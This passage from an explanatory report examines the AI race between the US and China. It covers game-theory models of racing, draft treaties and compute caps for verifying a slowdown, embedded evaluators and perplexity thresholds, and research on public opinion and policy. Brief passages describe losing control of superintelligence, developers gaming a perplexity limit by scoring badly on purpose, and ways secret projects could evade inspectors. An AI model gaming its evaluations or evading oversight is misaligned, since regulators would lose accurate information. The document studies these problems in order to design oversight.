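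A discussion confined to one country may also have no effect on the race, however many minds it changes there. Suppose Americans debate superintelligence and come to see a lone victory as worth 3, while Chinese leaders still see it as worth 5. China then races whatever the United States does. Knowing this, the United States still races too, because racing is worth 2 to it and holding back is worth 0.

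Debate could even make matters worse, because warnings draw attention to the prize as well as the danger. If years of headlines convince leaders that victory is worth 8 and that the danger reduces this by 3, a lone racer gets 5 and both states are back in the prisoner's dilemma. Campaigners have to raise leaders' estimate of the danger by more than they raise the estimate of the prize.

### Are the rivals hunting a stag?

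Landemore and Tang think the real race is already a stag hunt. The name comes from Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them keep to their posts. Any hunter can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal, and then the others go hungry. In the AI race, the stag is frontier development slow enough to be safe, and the hare is a temporary lead.

Landemore and Tang see two races, one inside the other. Companies race each other, and so do the American and Chinese governments. The fear that China will win is the main argument American companies and officials use against binding regulation, so ending the race between governments would take away the companies' best excuse for opposing it. Landemore and Tang conclude that rivals need assurance about one another more than they need a world authority to coerce them.

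The stag hunt describes well what some executives say they want, but it takes the disputed payoffs for granted. For anyone who thinks the danger is a hoax, racing (the hare) is worth more than pacing together (a share of the stag). Cooperation is also more likely to fail in large groups. If five developers need everyone to pace, and each is 90% reliable, the chance that all four of a developer's rivals will do so is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, just under the two-thirds required in the example above.

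Abraham and colleagues work out exactly when the game changes. Two countries each develop artificial general intelligence carefully or quickly. *A* is the value of getting there first and *B* the value of getting there second. If only one country hurries, the careful one still wins with probability *x*, which is less than a half. Hurrying by either country imposes a cost *c* on both. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when

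(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

and a coordination game, much like a stag hunt, when *c* is larger. The left side is the extra chance of winning that a country gains by hurrying alone, multiplied by what winning adds. Say that first place is worth 10 and second place 2, and that hurrying raises the chance of winning from 50% to 75%. The temptation is then worth 0.25 × 8 = 2. If both countries think the shared danger costs more than 2, they have a reason to cooperate. They could also reduce the temptation by raising *B*, which is what proposals to share the technology aim to do.

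In this model, a country always does better to hurry if its rival is hurrying, because Abraham and colleagues assume that one hurried project is as dangerous for the world as two. They acknowledge that a second racer might increase the danger, which would make joining a race less attractive.

They also consider a race in which countries choose again and again until one of them succeeds. Suppose that at the moment of success, hurrying alone is worth 1 unit more than cooperating, even after subtracting the danger. If each round has a 10% chance of success, both countries will keep cooperating as long as careful development earns about 0.11 more per round in ordinary returns than hurrying. If the chance is 50%, it has to earn 1 more. Cooperation is therefore easier to sustain while the goal is distant, which strengthens the case for starting early. But careful development may earn less in the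 meantime, since customers tend to buy the newest model. Another RAND study, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), adds risks that accumulate along the way and finds that they too could create conditions for cooperation.

The forum post against the prisoner's dilemma uses a simpler rule. If doom is *D* times as bad as victory is good, the race becomes a stag hunt once the chance of doom exceeds 1/(1 + *D*). For someone who thinks doom is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%. Amodei and Musk have each said they think the chance of doom is at least that high. Ash's figure of more than 50% would be right only for someone who thinks doom is no worse than victory is good. Some powerful people might come close to that view. One reader of the post observed that a leader who expects superintelligence to save him from dying of old age may value victory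 almost without limit.

### Can knowing more about rivals raise the danger?

The best-known model of an AI race comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In it, several teams try to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has an ability, drawn at random between 0 and a number μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its ability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's level of safety is the chance that its AI works as intended, so a team that wins with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

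A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If one team succeeds, each of the others gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. When *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues calculate how much safety the teams choose when none of them can gain by changing its own choice. With μ set at 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

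| | Teams know nobody's ability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, full enmity (*e* = 1) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, half the enmity (*e* = 0.5) | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, full enmity (*e* = 1) | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Less enmity and fewer teams make the race safer, but information, surprisingly, makes it more dangerous. When everyone's ability is public, the leader knows exactly how close its nearest rival is, and it cuts safety until the rival no longer finds it worthwhile to take even greater risks to overtake it. With full enmity, a leader that is ahead by 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. A leader that is ahead by 1 or more doesn't cut safety at all. Teams that know nobody's ability, including their own, can't tell whether cutting safety would win the race, so they take fewer risks.

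An exception to this pattern is that public information can be safer than private information when enmity is low and ability matters little compared with risk-taking. Having no information is always at least as safe as either.

"Information" here means knowledge of who is ahead, not knowledge of the danger, so the result is no argument against public discussion of superintelligence risk. It does bear on what inspectors should publish. A report that a laboratory follows the agreed safety measures could reassure its rivals, while a report that it is two months behind the leader might tempt both laboratories to cut corners. But negotiators may need some information about who is ahead. Armstrong and colleagues admit that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that agreements require, and the teams in their model cannot make agreements. Secrecy also leaves the public with less to debate,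 and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that racing encourages it.

### Does winning defeat the purpose of racing?

In November 2024 a US congressional commission on China recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence. A month later, in *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argued that the reasons for a race to acquire it are also reasons to avoid one.

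Katzke and Futerman accept two assumptions that supporters of a race need. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, strong enough to undermine a rival's nuclear deterrent. The second is that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. They derive dangers at each stage of the race from these assumptions.

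Before anyone wins, the state that is behind has a reason to attack. If Beijing expects an American project to leave China defenceless, a limited strike on data centres or chip factories may look less dangerous than waiting. The United States could avoid this risk if China didn't understand what was at stake, but then there would be no race. It could try to hide the project, but its enormous data centres and electricity use would be hard to conceal. China would also have less reason to attack if the race were so close that it expected to win, but then the United States would have no spare time for safety.

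A state that got past this danger might still lose control of the AI it had built, since a system able to defeat the armies of great powers could also defeat that state's own army. A lead of months would be decisive only if AI improved extremely fast, and researchers would then have the least time to adapt their methods of control.

Even if the system obeyed its makers, whoever ran the American project could use it to end the democracy that Americans had raced to protect from authoritarian rule.

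Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt. In their example, each state gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state does better on average by cooperating if the chance that the other cooperates is more than one in nine. Inspectors could therefore miss a good deal of cheating and still give the states enough confidence to cooperate.

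Fear of the technology isn't enough by itself to stop a country from building it, as another of their examples shows. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it, and a 20% chance that China will build it if America does not. If it considers a Chinese victory as bad as losing control, it will build. It would hold back if the chance of China building it fell below 10%.

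The argument works well against people who want to race because they expect a decisive advantage. It is weaker against those who expect AI to strengthen countries gradually, as electricity did. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that the dominant view in American politics favours a general lead in technology, which need not involve a race to superintelligence. People who hold that view may never face the dangers Katzke and Futerman describe, but they also have less reason to fear that a pause on superintelligence would be fatal. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that a country that races makes its opponents more likely to race, so it creates part of the threat it is responding to.

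### When would a selfish state stop?

After the Statement on Superintelligence appeared in October 2025, James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, wrote that stopping unilaterally would "hand an enormous advantage to China". He pointed to Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, who had announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) reply in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that a moratorium can be in a state's own interest. Their May preprint has not been peer-reviewed, and two of the seven authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which launched the Statement.

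Two states choose once between pausing, which is perfectly safe, and racing, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if the racer wins. Roussel and colleagues base the 15% on surveys of AI researchers. If no catastrophe occurs, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. In a catastrophe, each state suffers a loss of *C*, which can be far greater than 1. The results also depend on how far ahead the leader is and on how uncertain the technology makes the outcome.

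The combinations produce four possible "worlds":

- **Safe Harmony:** catastrophe looks so costly that each state pauses even if the other races.
- **Trust:** each state pauses if it expects the other to, as in a stag hunt.
- **Preemption:** both states race, because each fears the other's victory more than a catastrophe.
- **Subversion:** the leader pauses, but the state behind takes its chance to overtake.

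For evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race with little uncertainty, their formulas make a joint pause stable once *C*, the harm of a catastrophe relative to the benefit of winning, reaches about 1.6. Pausing alone becomes worthwhile at about 8.9. Doubling the uncertainty about the technology lowers these thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a state has less to gain from sprinting when it may not win anyway.

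These thresholds are low for an event that might kill everyone, and they depend heavily on the 15% risk. In the model, a state that takes little risk also gains little speed. If a leader instead believes that racing gives the same boost in speed with only a 1% risk, the threshold for a joint pause rises from 1.6 to about 38. People who agree about how terrible a catastrophe would be can therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same mathematics if they disagree about how likely it is.

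A large lead causes a different problem. If the leader would win 88% of the time when both states made the same choice, it would pause even against a racing rival once *C* passed about 1.4, but the state behind would not join a pause until *C* reached about 3.6. Between those values, the leader pauses while the state behind keeps racing. In this model, the American lead that Amodei hopes to keep makes it easier for the United States to be careful but harder to persuade China to join a pause.

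Roussel and colleagues say the room for a moratorium looks limited at present, but argue that it is growing because people see the danger as more serious. They cite open letters, polls, the Bletchley summit and President Biden's executive order of October 2023. Most of this evidence concerns the beliefs of researchers and the public, but the model depends on the beliefs of the leaders who decide. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, and in September he called the danger a hoax.

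### What exactly is the difficulty?

In 2022, long before most of these papers, Grace questioned the inevitability argument. She complained that people imagined coordination as a heroic world treaty that every rational party would want to break. Coordination often needs no treaty, just as the whole world coordinates on not eating sand because almost nobody has an interest in eating it. If building superintelligence would probably kill the builder, spreading accurate information about that danger might stop most people. Researchers in many countries have also left some valuable technologies, such as human cloning, unused without a single agreement between them.

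She described three games to show how a state's best choice depends on the danger. In an ordinary arms race, weapons cost 1 and a state that alone has them takes 10 from its rival, so everyone builds. In a "suicide race", any building destroys everyone, so no sensible state builds, whatever others do. The third game falls in between, with a 50% chance that building destroys everyone. A state then does best to copy its rival. With her numbers, holding back is the better choice only if the chance that the rival also holds back is above 80%.

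That is much more demanding than the one-in-nine chance in Katzke and Futerman's example, even though both games are stag hunts. The numbers behind both results are invented, as are those behind the two-thirds figure. In all the models, enough shared fear makes cooperation possible, but they can't be used to work out how much trust a president needs.

Grace also built a spreadsheet in which players divide their effort between safety and speed. In one version, uncontrolled AI has a 7% chance of causing doom, the opponent puts all its effort into speed, and half of the player's safety work also helps the opponent. The player does better by putting all its effort into safety and letting the opponent win than by racing, because making the probable winner safer is worth more than a chance to win unsafely. The result depends on the opponent using the safety research, which a hostile state might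 refuse to do.

She also objected to the word "we" in the American argument that "we" can't slow down because China wouldn't. If the United States really would stop if China did, China is in an excellent position to end the race by proposing that both countries stop, and someone should be making that case in Beijing.

By April 2026, Grace had become blunter. In *An easy coordination problem?* (Grace, 2026), she asked what exactly prevents Altman, Amodei, Musk and Hassabis from agreeing to pause, given that all four say AI poses a huge risk. She added that the leader of China would have to agree too, and asked whether nobody had a way to contact him.

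In September, after Amodei called for pacing, the other three executives expressed support within days, but they did not agree on a shared limit or a way to check it. OpenAI and Anthropic have since paused some training, but separately. The US government could have helped the companies coordinate, but it refused. Stopping the race is therefore difficult for more reasons than a failure of imagination among the four executives, though Grace is right that they have not tried everything.

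### What survives of the argument?

The claims about the prize and about the spread of knowledge weaken each other. If rivals can copy an advance within months, a lead doesn't last, and winning is worth less than claimed. The two claims fit together only if a few months' lead is enough to win permanently. That requires AI to improve extremely fast near the end, when losing control is also most likely. People can consistently believe in a decisive prize only if they accept more danger than Trump or Huang will admit.

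The two governments distrust each other, and so far neither has given the other much reason to stop. They can reduce this distrust, but how much depends on whether inspectors could detect a secret project early enough. If inspectors couldn't, the governments would probably race even in a stag hunt, where each side prefers to cooperate as long as the other does.

Restraint can change when someone wins and how carefully they build AI, so it doesn't follow that restraint "only changes who wins". The argument is much stronger against one developer or one country stopping alone for long. In the worked example, a lone pacer gets nothing in either game, and pausing alone is worthwhile only under the more optimistic settings of Roussel and colleagues' model. Most campaigners instead want everyone to stop or slow down together. That is possible only if the leaders on both sides believe in the danger,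 and one of them says he doesn't.

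## Could a slowdown be checked and enforced?

Even if the leaders of the United States and China both came to believe in the danger, each would still want proof that the other had slowed down. They would need verification, in which someone other than the inspected party checks whether that party is keeping an agreement. Training a frontier model takes chips, buildings, electricity and skilled people. Any of these can reveal cheating, though some are much easier to monitor than others.

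### What inspectors could look for

New chips are the easiest to track. A frontier training run needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and few companies can make them. The governments that host those companies could register each chip at the factory and trace it to its buyer. This would miss the chips already in use. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the world's total. Police and intelligence agencies would therefore have to find these older chips too, even if new ones soon outnumber them.

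Large data centres are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. Intelligence agencies could look for them in power records and satellite images, and employees could report them. But finding a data centre doesn't reveal whether its chips are training a new model or running an existing one for customers, since the same chips can do both.

Inspectors currently need physical access to the chips to tell these uses apart. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant monitoring built into the chips will eventually allow fewer visits. Methods for checking chips remotely are at an early stage, and an owner could defeat some of them by not updating the chips' software. Inspectors who counted only training operations would also miss the gains from letting a finished model reason for longer.

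Research is harder to observe than hardware. Inspectors can interview researchers, hear from whistleblowers or work inside a company. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, few enough to make interviews practical. Still, a researcher can think of a better algorithm without a large facility and keep it secret.

### How better algorithms weaken a limit on compute

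Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a cap fixed at 10²⁵ operations would, after two years, allow a model as capable as one that needed 9 × 10²⁵ operations when the cap was set. After four years, that figure would be 81 × 10²⁵. To hold capability at its original level, regulators would have to lower the cap to about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations after two years.

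Progress is also uneven. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about 7.2 in one step, which equals nearly two years of average progress. A regulator who lowered the cap on a fixed schedule would have had no warning.

### The draft agreement

Scher and his co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and they published their draft in November 2025. The United States and China would lead a coalition open to every state, and would sit on an executive council that could later admit others. Its main rules are:

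- **Above 10²⁴ operations:** nobody may train a model.
- **Between 10²² and 10²⁴:** a developer needs approval, and inspectors check that it uses only permitted methods.
- **Below 10²²:** anyone may train a model without permission.
- **Chips:** more than 16 Nvidia H100s, or their equivalent, may operate only in a monitored facility. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025.
- **Research:** nobody may work on making general AI more capable or on anything that would defeat the inspectors. Narrow applications such as self-driving cars are exempt.

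The upper limit is strict enough that nobody could train another model like China's DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10²⁴. People could keep using both of these models.

The draft also restricts research because its limit on unmonitored chips would weaken as algorithms improved. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. At that rate, sixteen of them would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and about two years to reach 10²⁴, so an unmonitored cluster of that size looks fairly harmless. But if algorithms became three times as efficient each year, then after two years the same 16 chips could train a model as capable as the original 10²⁴ one in about 80 days. If algorithms kept improving, inspectors would eventually have to watch home computers, which Scher and colleagues think may be impossible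 and would certainly be wrong. They instead propose that governments forbid some research, which they admit is normally a bad idea.

Enforcement would start with export controls on chips and chip-making equipment for states outside the agreement, along with sanctions and visa bans. If these failed, members could disrupt a project by other means. Scher and colleagues don't say exactly what those means would be, but they compare this step to past interventions against states that broke arms-control agreements, so it could include sabotage or force.

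Members might have little time to use any of these tools. Ten thousand H100s at full speed would pass 10²⁴ operations in about 28 hours. Superintelligence would presumably take far more compute, but nobody knows how much. A state that expelled the inspectors would already have the chips. Scher and colleagues concede that scrapping the chips and their supply chain could give others a decade or more to react. They would still keep the chips, because people could then go on using existing AI and governments would be more likely to accept the deal.

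They also concede that the world would lose beneficial AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and industry and financial markets would suffer. They say no government is yet willing to sign, so governments could start with transparency and confidence-building measures and add restrictions as their concern grew. A partial halt would gain little time. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain six months before a Chinese company caught up, and a pause by both countries might gain a couple of years before somebody else did.

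Scher and colleagues believed their plan would work if governments adopted it at once. They also warned that once AI could do a substantial part of AI research, limiting training would no longer be enough, and inspectors would have to control how people use existing models. METR's finding that AI accounts for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic suggests that point may be close. A government that adopted the plan today would probably need more intrusive inspections than Scher and colleagues described.

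### When should it end?

Scher and colleagues would keep the restrictions until the danger has passed, possibly for decades. Signs that it has passed might include a years-long record of solving problems in alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), expert agreement that alignment methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious AI project under global monitoring. The list does not include the public buy-in that the Statement on Superintelligence calls for.

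A government will hesitate to join an agreement it sees no way out of. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a July workshop paper (Finke, 2026), looks for exit terms in earlier treaties on nuclear, biological and naval weapons and on the environment. None of these treaties sets conditions for ending the whole agreement once it has achieved its purpose. Their exit terms mostly cover individual states that want to leave early.

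Finke judges possible conditions for relaxing the limits by whether they track the real danger, leave states enough control over their own affairs, are easy to verify, and have worked in earlier treaties, in that order of importance. A fixed end date is easy to verify, but developers who expected the limits to lapse would spend the last months preparing for rapid development. Letting a council of experts decide could track the danger more closely, but governments might disagree with its judgement and resent being bound by it.

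Finke recommends combining the two. The agreement would run for a fixed period and start by setting up a new organisation to work out the conditions for developing AI safely afterwards. The cap on compute would then rise in steps. A state could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, a period chosen because the fastest frontier data centre so far took about that long to build. The notice should let members stay ahead of an outsider that had just acquired enough chips.

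Four months looks much too short if the United States or China leaves. Both already have large data centres, so the other would have four months to prepare for a race its rival had been planning in private.

### Evaluators inside the company

AI companies' proposals from late 2026 are narrower, and a single country could adopt them. One, from September, would embed outside evaluators in each frontier developer. As Amodei puts it in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, they would check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether the developer follows the safety practices it claims to follow.

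Anthropic began giving METR employee-level access on 15 October, starting with six people. They have company computers, office space and access to internal tools, much as Anthropic's own risk staff do, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Employees may talk to them as colleagues, except about customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. Anthropic can require redactions in a few predefined categories but cannot veto publication, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that METR is the only organisation with this much access. Organisations in the lowest access tier need Anthropic's approval to publish.

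Anthropic defends the arrangement by comparing it to bank supervision, the sa​me comparison Karpf attacked. Jacob Krell, a security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, thinks the comparison counts against the company, because banks get whole teams of examiners and have decades of experience with them, whereas six people would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. He is right about the numbers, but six insiders can still find things that no outsider would know to ask about.

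Openness also carries a risk. When METR reported on the speed of Anthropic's research in November, in a study separate from the embedded team's work, Anthropic withheld the details of what was driving the acceleration. Co-founder Sam McCandlish gave commercial secrecy as one reason. He also said, in the post that ETV Bharat reproduces, that the details could show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is serious, but a company with something to hide could also give it. An inspector who sees everything but publishes only a verdict could solve the problem, provided that rivals trust the inspector.

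### A speed limit on self-improvement

On 30 November, Amodei set out five principles for a law on frontier AI, including embedded evaluators. Companies would also have to assess the risks before they train a new frontier model or use it internally. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and regulators could block their release and further training. Developers would have to stop at capability thresholds if their safety and security had not kept up. The most novel principle is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the possible wait of 60 to 90 days mentioned earlier, which would apply only to models significantly more capable than the last.

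Such a wait matters most when progress is fastest. Suppose again that the first generation of models takes 12 months to build and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Ten generations then take about 24 months. A three-month wait after each would extend this to as much as 54 months, and no generation could follow another in less than three months. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with older models during the wait. A developer might also avoid the wait by releasing many small improvements, none of them "significantly" more capable than the last.

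Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the wait, during which it may use a new model for safety and security work but not to make future models more capable. In the example, waits of this length would add less than five months over the ten generations. Amodei says the wait could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that no outsider can confirm that Anthropic is following the 14-day rule or that it delayed its next training run by six weeks. There is some evidence for the delay because Anthropic also disclosed it in its October share prospectus, where a false statement could bring legal trouble. No such document supports the 14-day rule. METR's team could check whether Anthropic is following it, but Amodei does not say that anyone will.

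Tech Trenches also contrasts the essay with a draft bill, leaked in October, that Anthropic was promoting in Congress. The bill would have let the Commerce Department stop a model only by going to court and pointing to an imminent threat of losses above $1 billion or of more than 50 people killed or badly hurt. It would also have overridden some state rules. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei now wants a federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling". The new position is stronger, but the speed limit has no bill text or sponsor yet.

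### Limiting capability instead of compute

OpenAI published its own proposal on the same day, 30 November 2026. The post, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, builds on a 22 November essay by Jakub Pachocki, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Altman and Brockman would use perplexity, alongside other tests, to set the capability thresholds that developers could pass only with sufficient safeguards.

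Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text it has not seen. Suppose a model gives the correct next piece a probability of 1/2 in one place and 1/8 in another. The geometric mean of the two is 1/4, and the perplexity is its inverse, 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely options. A perfect predictor would score 1.

Developers usually report the logarithm of perplexity. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki gives about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A later model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 for GPT-3.5 to 2.1 for the later model. Pachocki expects more "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68, but doesn't know what they will be.

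A limit on perplexity has an advantage over a cap on compute because it applies to the model that training produces, so better algorithms don't loosen it. But perplexity only reflects pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Later training can make a model far more capable without improving its score. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same, though they were released nearly three years apart. A limit set in 2023 just beyond GPT-4's score would have held back very little of what OpenAI did next.

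Scores are also hard to compare because developers divide text into pieces differently and test on different material. OpenAI's figures come from its own internal code, so outsiders can't verify them, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Microsoft published a directly comparable score of 0.819, but only because OpenAI let it use the same test. If a limit were binding, a developer close to it would want a bad score, so inspectors would have to run the test themselves on text the developer had not seen.

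To pass the first threshold, a developer would have to show that people can reliably monitor what its models are doing. Pachocki has not proposed a number or a date for that threshold, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Altman and Brockman also do not specify who would enforce it.

### Cheats, police and great powers

The most common objection to any agreement is that countries could run secret projects. A government could hide a few hundred chips in an ordinary building, but a frontier data centre is much harder to conceal. If four independent detection methods each had a 40% chance of finding a secret site before it opened, at least one would succeed 87% of the time. The true figure would be lower, since a state that can evade one method can probably evade others. Imperfect inspection could still be enough for rivals who would prefer to cooperate,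 because they need confidence in each other rather than certainty. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that large secret state facilities probably did not exist yet, but that becomes harder to be sure of with each year that passes without monitoring.

Governments could also abuse the monitoring. An agency that tracks chips and questions researchers could harass critics or steal a competitor's secrets. Scher and colleagues answer that superintelligence is the greater threat to freedom, because on the present course perhaps one to ten people would control it. They propose limiting the inspectors' authority and having several countries oversee them. Their comparison is persuasive only if superintelligence is coming soon. If it is 40 years away, people would live under the monitoring for decades with little benefit.

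The burdens would be unequal too. Amodei's law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so most start-ups would be exempt. But a company trying to catch up would face the same tests and delays as Anthropic, with far less money. A country with no frontier developer would give up the chance to have one, under rules made by a two-member council. Scher and colleagues suggest offering such countries security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses.

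The hardest objection to answer is that nobody could force the United States or China to comply. Finke assumes that a great power would keep its word mainly to protect its reputation. Some researchers have proposed that members of an agreement jointly hold the keys to one another's AI infrastructure, so that any member could halt the others' development, but no such system exists. Sanctions and export controls can restrain smaller states, but without such a system, the United States and China would comply only while they thought the agreement served them. Inspections would still give each of them some warning that the other had decided to stop complying.

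### Which parts need public consent?

Companies can admit evaluators, publish perplexity scores and wait 14 days without anyone's permission, and they can stop doing these things whenever they like. The government needs an act of Congress to block a model or make every frontier developer wait 90 days. Export controls on chips already exist, and the president can tighten many of them without a new law.

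The public would have to accept much more under the draft agreement. As a formal treaty, it would need 67 votes in the US Senate, where the Democrats will have 56, so at least 11 Republicans would have to support it. It would bar scientists from some research, and its effect on markets would affect people's pensions. Pollsters have not yet asked Americans whether they would accept foreign inspectors and a smaller pension in return for a halt.

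OpenAI's proposal raises the question of how much smarter than people AI should ever become, which engineers can't settle. Altman says society will soon have to decide this, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), but he does not say how. Voters are unlikely to have a view on whether log-perplexity should stop at 0.70, but a citizens' assembly could say what machines should never be able to do and leave experts to work out which measurements would give enough warning.

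Consent would also have to last. A 20-year halt would span five American presidential elections, and under Finke's withdrawal clause any winner could cite an extraordinary event and withdraw the United States four months later.

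## Has public pressure changed the course of dangerous technologies before?

A halt lasting through five presidential elections would need politicians to keep listening to voters for twenty years. Political scientists have tried to measure how much, if at all, politicians listen, and historians still disagree about how protest affected nuclear weapons.

### Does public opinion move policy?

In 2003 the sociologist Paul Burstein reviewed studies in major journals of whether public opinion affects policy. They found an effect in about three quarters of the cases tested, and in at least a third it was large enough to matter. The effect was stronger on issues people cared about, and it remained when researchers accounted for interest groups, parties and elites.

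Most such studies start from polls, though, and pollsters ask about issues already in the news. Burstein later argued that a representative sample of policies, including obscure ones, gives a more accurate picture. *Democracy's Denominator* covers hundreds of issues on the American national agenda between 1947 and 2000 and reports little or no link between opinion and policy. On the issues with the most media attention, the link was negative. That contradicts Burstein's review on heavily covered issues, which now include AI.

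In 2014, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page published the best-known pessimistic result on public influence over US policy. For 1,779 policy changes that pollsters had asked Americans about between 1981 and 2002, they estimated support at the middle of the income distribution and at the 90th percentile, then checked whether the government adopted each change within four years. With interest groups and affluent opinion held constant, a proposal's chance of adoption stayed near 30% whether few or most middle-income Americans wanted it. The chance was about 18% when 20% of affluent Americans supported a proposal, and about 45% when 80% did.

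Middle-income and affluent Americans mostly want the same things, so it is hard to tell whose wishes the government is following. The correlation between their preferences is 0.94, or 0.78 after Gilens and Page's correction for survey error. Bashir (2015) simulated data with the lower correlation and set each group's true influence. When he gave middle-income citizens just over half the influence of the affluent, Gilens and Page's method still estimated their influence as essentially zero in more than 20% of trials. Gilens has disputed the simulation. In a simpler comparison that doesn't depend on it, Bashir found that middle-income Americans got the changes that at least 80% of them wanted 47% of the time, compared with 52% for the affluent.

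Enns (2026) argues in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* that Gilens's earlier work has a different problem. Gilens had looked only at policies on which support differed between income groups by more than 10 percentage points, which can hide a government's response to both groups. A reader's comment on *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires* (2026), a post by the statistician Andrew Gelman, suggests an example. Suppose a government gives rich and poor equal weight. A policy supported by 30% of the poor and 70% of the rich then has a 50% chance of passing, and so does one supported by 70% of the poor and 30% of the rich. A researcher who sees only these two policies will find that more support among the poor made no difference, and may conclude that the government ignores them. Policies that both groups love or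 both hate would show otherwise, but the method leaves them out.

Enns finds that policy follows the general public's preferences, even after allowing for organised interests. In an earlier article, *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation*, he found that policy ends up about where it would if politicians represented the middle class and ignored the affluent. These findings don't rule out a large advantage for the very rich, because Gilens's "affluent" family earned just over $155,000 in 2022 terms, about what two schoolteachers in Bakersfield, California, earn together. Gelman told Enns that it still seems "rich people rule", and Enns agreed that influence probably rises steeply near the top. This gap in the evidence is serious for AI, since those with the most to lose from a limit are billionaires and the companies they own.

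Bashir's comparison is also a warning for campaigners. Developing superintelligence is legal today, so limiting it would mean changing policy, and even policy changes that 80% of people want fail about half the time.

### What if the decision is about a foreign rival?

An agreement with China would be foreign policy, where leaders usually have more freedom to ignore public opinion. In *Public Opinion and Decisions About Military Force in Democracies* (2019), Tomz and colleagues tested whether opinion still affects leaders' decisions in this area. They asked 87 current and former members of the Israeli parliament to imagine that armed terrorists had crossed from Lebanon through a tunnel, and that Israel's security chiefs disagreed about attacking their bases. Members were randomly told either that more than 75% of voters wanted an attack or that more than 75% opposed one. They were more willing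 to attack when told the public was in favour, and they expected serious political damage if they defied public opinion.

According to the study's *Supplementary Information*, 30% of the members contacted took part. With only about 43 people in each group, a difference in support would need to be roughly 20 percentage points to stand out clearly from chance. An experiment this small can detect a large effect but can't measure it precisely.

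Public pressure can also make leaders more dangerous. *Atomic Responsiveness* describes an experiment in which high public support made British parliamentarians and American and British officials notably more willing to endorse using nuclear weapons first against a country that had none. Public support mattered less when they were considering retaliation. It also made other countries' nuclear threats seem more credible, according to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025). A public that feared losing to China more than it feared superintelligence could similarly push a president to race.

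Both experiments told participants what the public wanted, but real officials have to guess. Surveys of 4,852 foreign policy leaders and 13,687 American adults found that the leaders systematically misjudged public preferences on a wide range of issues. Politicians can't easily overlook a million people in a park, which gives demonstrations and referendums a use that polls lack.

### Fallout and the test ban

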